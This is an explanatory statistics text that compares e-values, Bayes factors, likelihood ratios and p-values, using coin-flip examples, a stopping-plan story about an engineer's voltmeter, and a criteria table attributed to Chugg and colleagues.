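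A small e-value need not be evidence for the null. For example, the gambler who always splits the money evenly ends with $1 whatever the coin does. The alternative also need not be something that anyone believes. Chugg and colleagues describe a test of random number generators that compresses their output with zip. If 1,000 supposedly random bits shrink to 980, the e-value against randomness is 2^20, or about a million. The test implies an alternative under which short zip files are probable, but nobody thinks that zip describes how the generator works.

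E-values differ most from Bayes factors when the null is composite. The gambler then plays a separate game against each null value and can claim no more than the smallest payoff. Suppose the coin is two-headed, fair or two-tailed, and the gambler bets everything on heads each time. If it lands heads four times, the game against the fair coin pays $16, so the e-value against "not two-headed" is at most 16, however improbable anyone thinks a fair coin is. The Bayes factor was 408 for the person who had given the fair coin little weight. An e-value therefore doesn't depend on a prior over the null values, but it still depends on the choice of alternative.

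Some Bayes factors with composite nulls still qualify. Chugg and colleagues give the t-test Bayes factor as an example. Its prior on the unknown standard deviation is improper, but both hypotheses share that prior, and the guarantee holds for every possible standard deviation.

### The choices behind a p-value

A p-value needs no prior, but as we saw at the start, it depends on the stopping plan. The analyst also has to decide which results count as more extreme than the observed one. For HHHHHT and a fair coin:

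| Plan | What counts as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Six flips | Many heads or many tails | 22% |
| Six flips | Many heads | 11% |
| Six flips | A long run of either side | 9.4% |
| Six flips | A long run of heads | 4.7% |
| Flip until the first tail | Many flips | 3.1% |

An analyst normally chooses a test that is good at detecting the kind of bias they suspect. The suspicion then affects the p-value through the choice of test, much as it affects a Bayes factor through the prior. If the analyst chooses in advance, each of these tests has its stated error rate, as does each of the gambler's strategies.

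The stopping plan can be hard for anyone else to check. Chugg and colleagues retell a story by the statistician John Pratt about an engineer who measures the voltage of electron tubes. A statistician calculates a p-value, then notices that the meter reads only up to 10. Every reading was below 10, but higher ones would have been cut off, so the p-value needs correcting. The engineer says she would have used a second, high-range meter for any such reading, which makes the original p-value right again. The next day she finds the second meter was broken, and the statistician has to recalculate. The readings stayed the same throughout, and so would the likelihood ratio and any Bayes factor whose prior doesn't depend on the equipment.

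P-values also break the requirement that a broader hypothesis should have at least as much support as a narrower one it contains. *p-values are inconsistent* gives an example from Schervish in which a single measurement of 2.18 comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The p-value is 0.0502 for the hypothesis that the mean lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.0498 for the hypothesis that it lies between −0.82 and 0.52. At the 5% level, a researcher would reject the wider range but not the narrower one inside it.

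Chugg and colleagues compare these measures on 21 criteria. The table gives their verdicts on four of them. "Best-fit ratio" is the likelihood ratio between the best-fitting values.

| Criterion | Simple likelihood ratio | Best-fit ratio | Bayes factor, personal prior | Bayes factor, prior set by rule | p-value | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every analyst | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
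| Long-run error rates | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usable if the stopping plan is unknown | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Some |
| Handles composite hypotheses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of these verdicts need qualifying. A prior set by rule gives every analyst the same answer only if they have agreed on the rule. The 1/k limit also limits the error rate of a Bayes factor against a simple null. The simple likelihood ratio meets the first three criteria without qualification, but it can't test "the drug works" until someone specifies the size of the effect.
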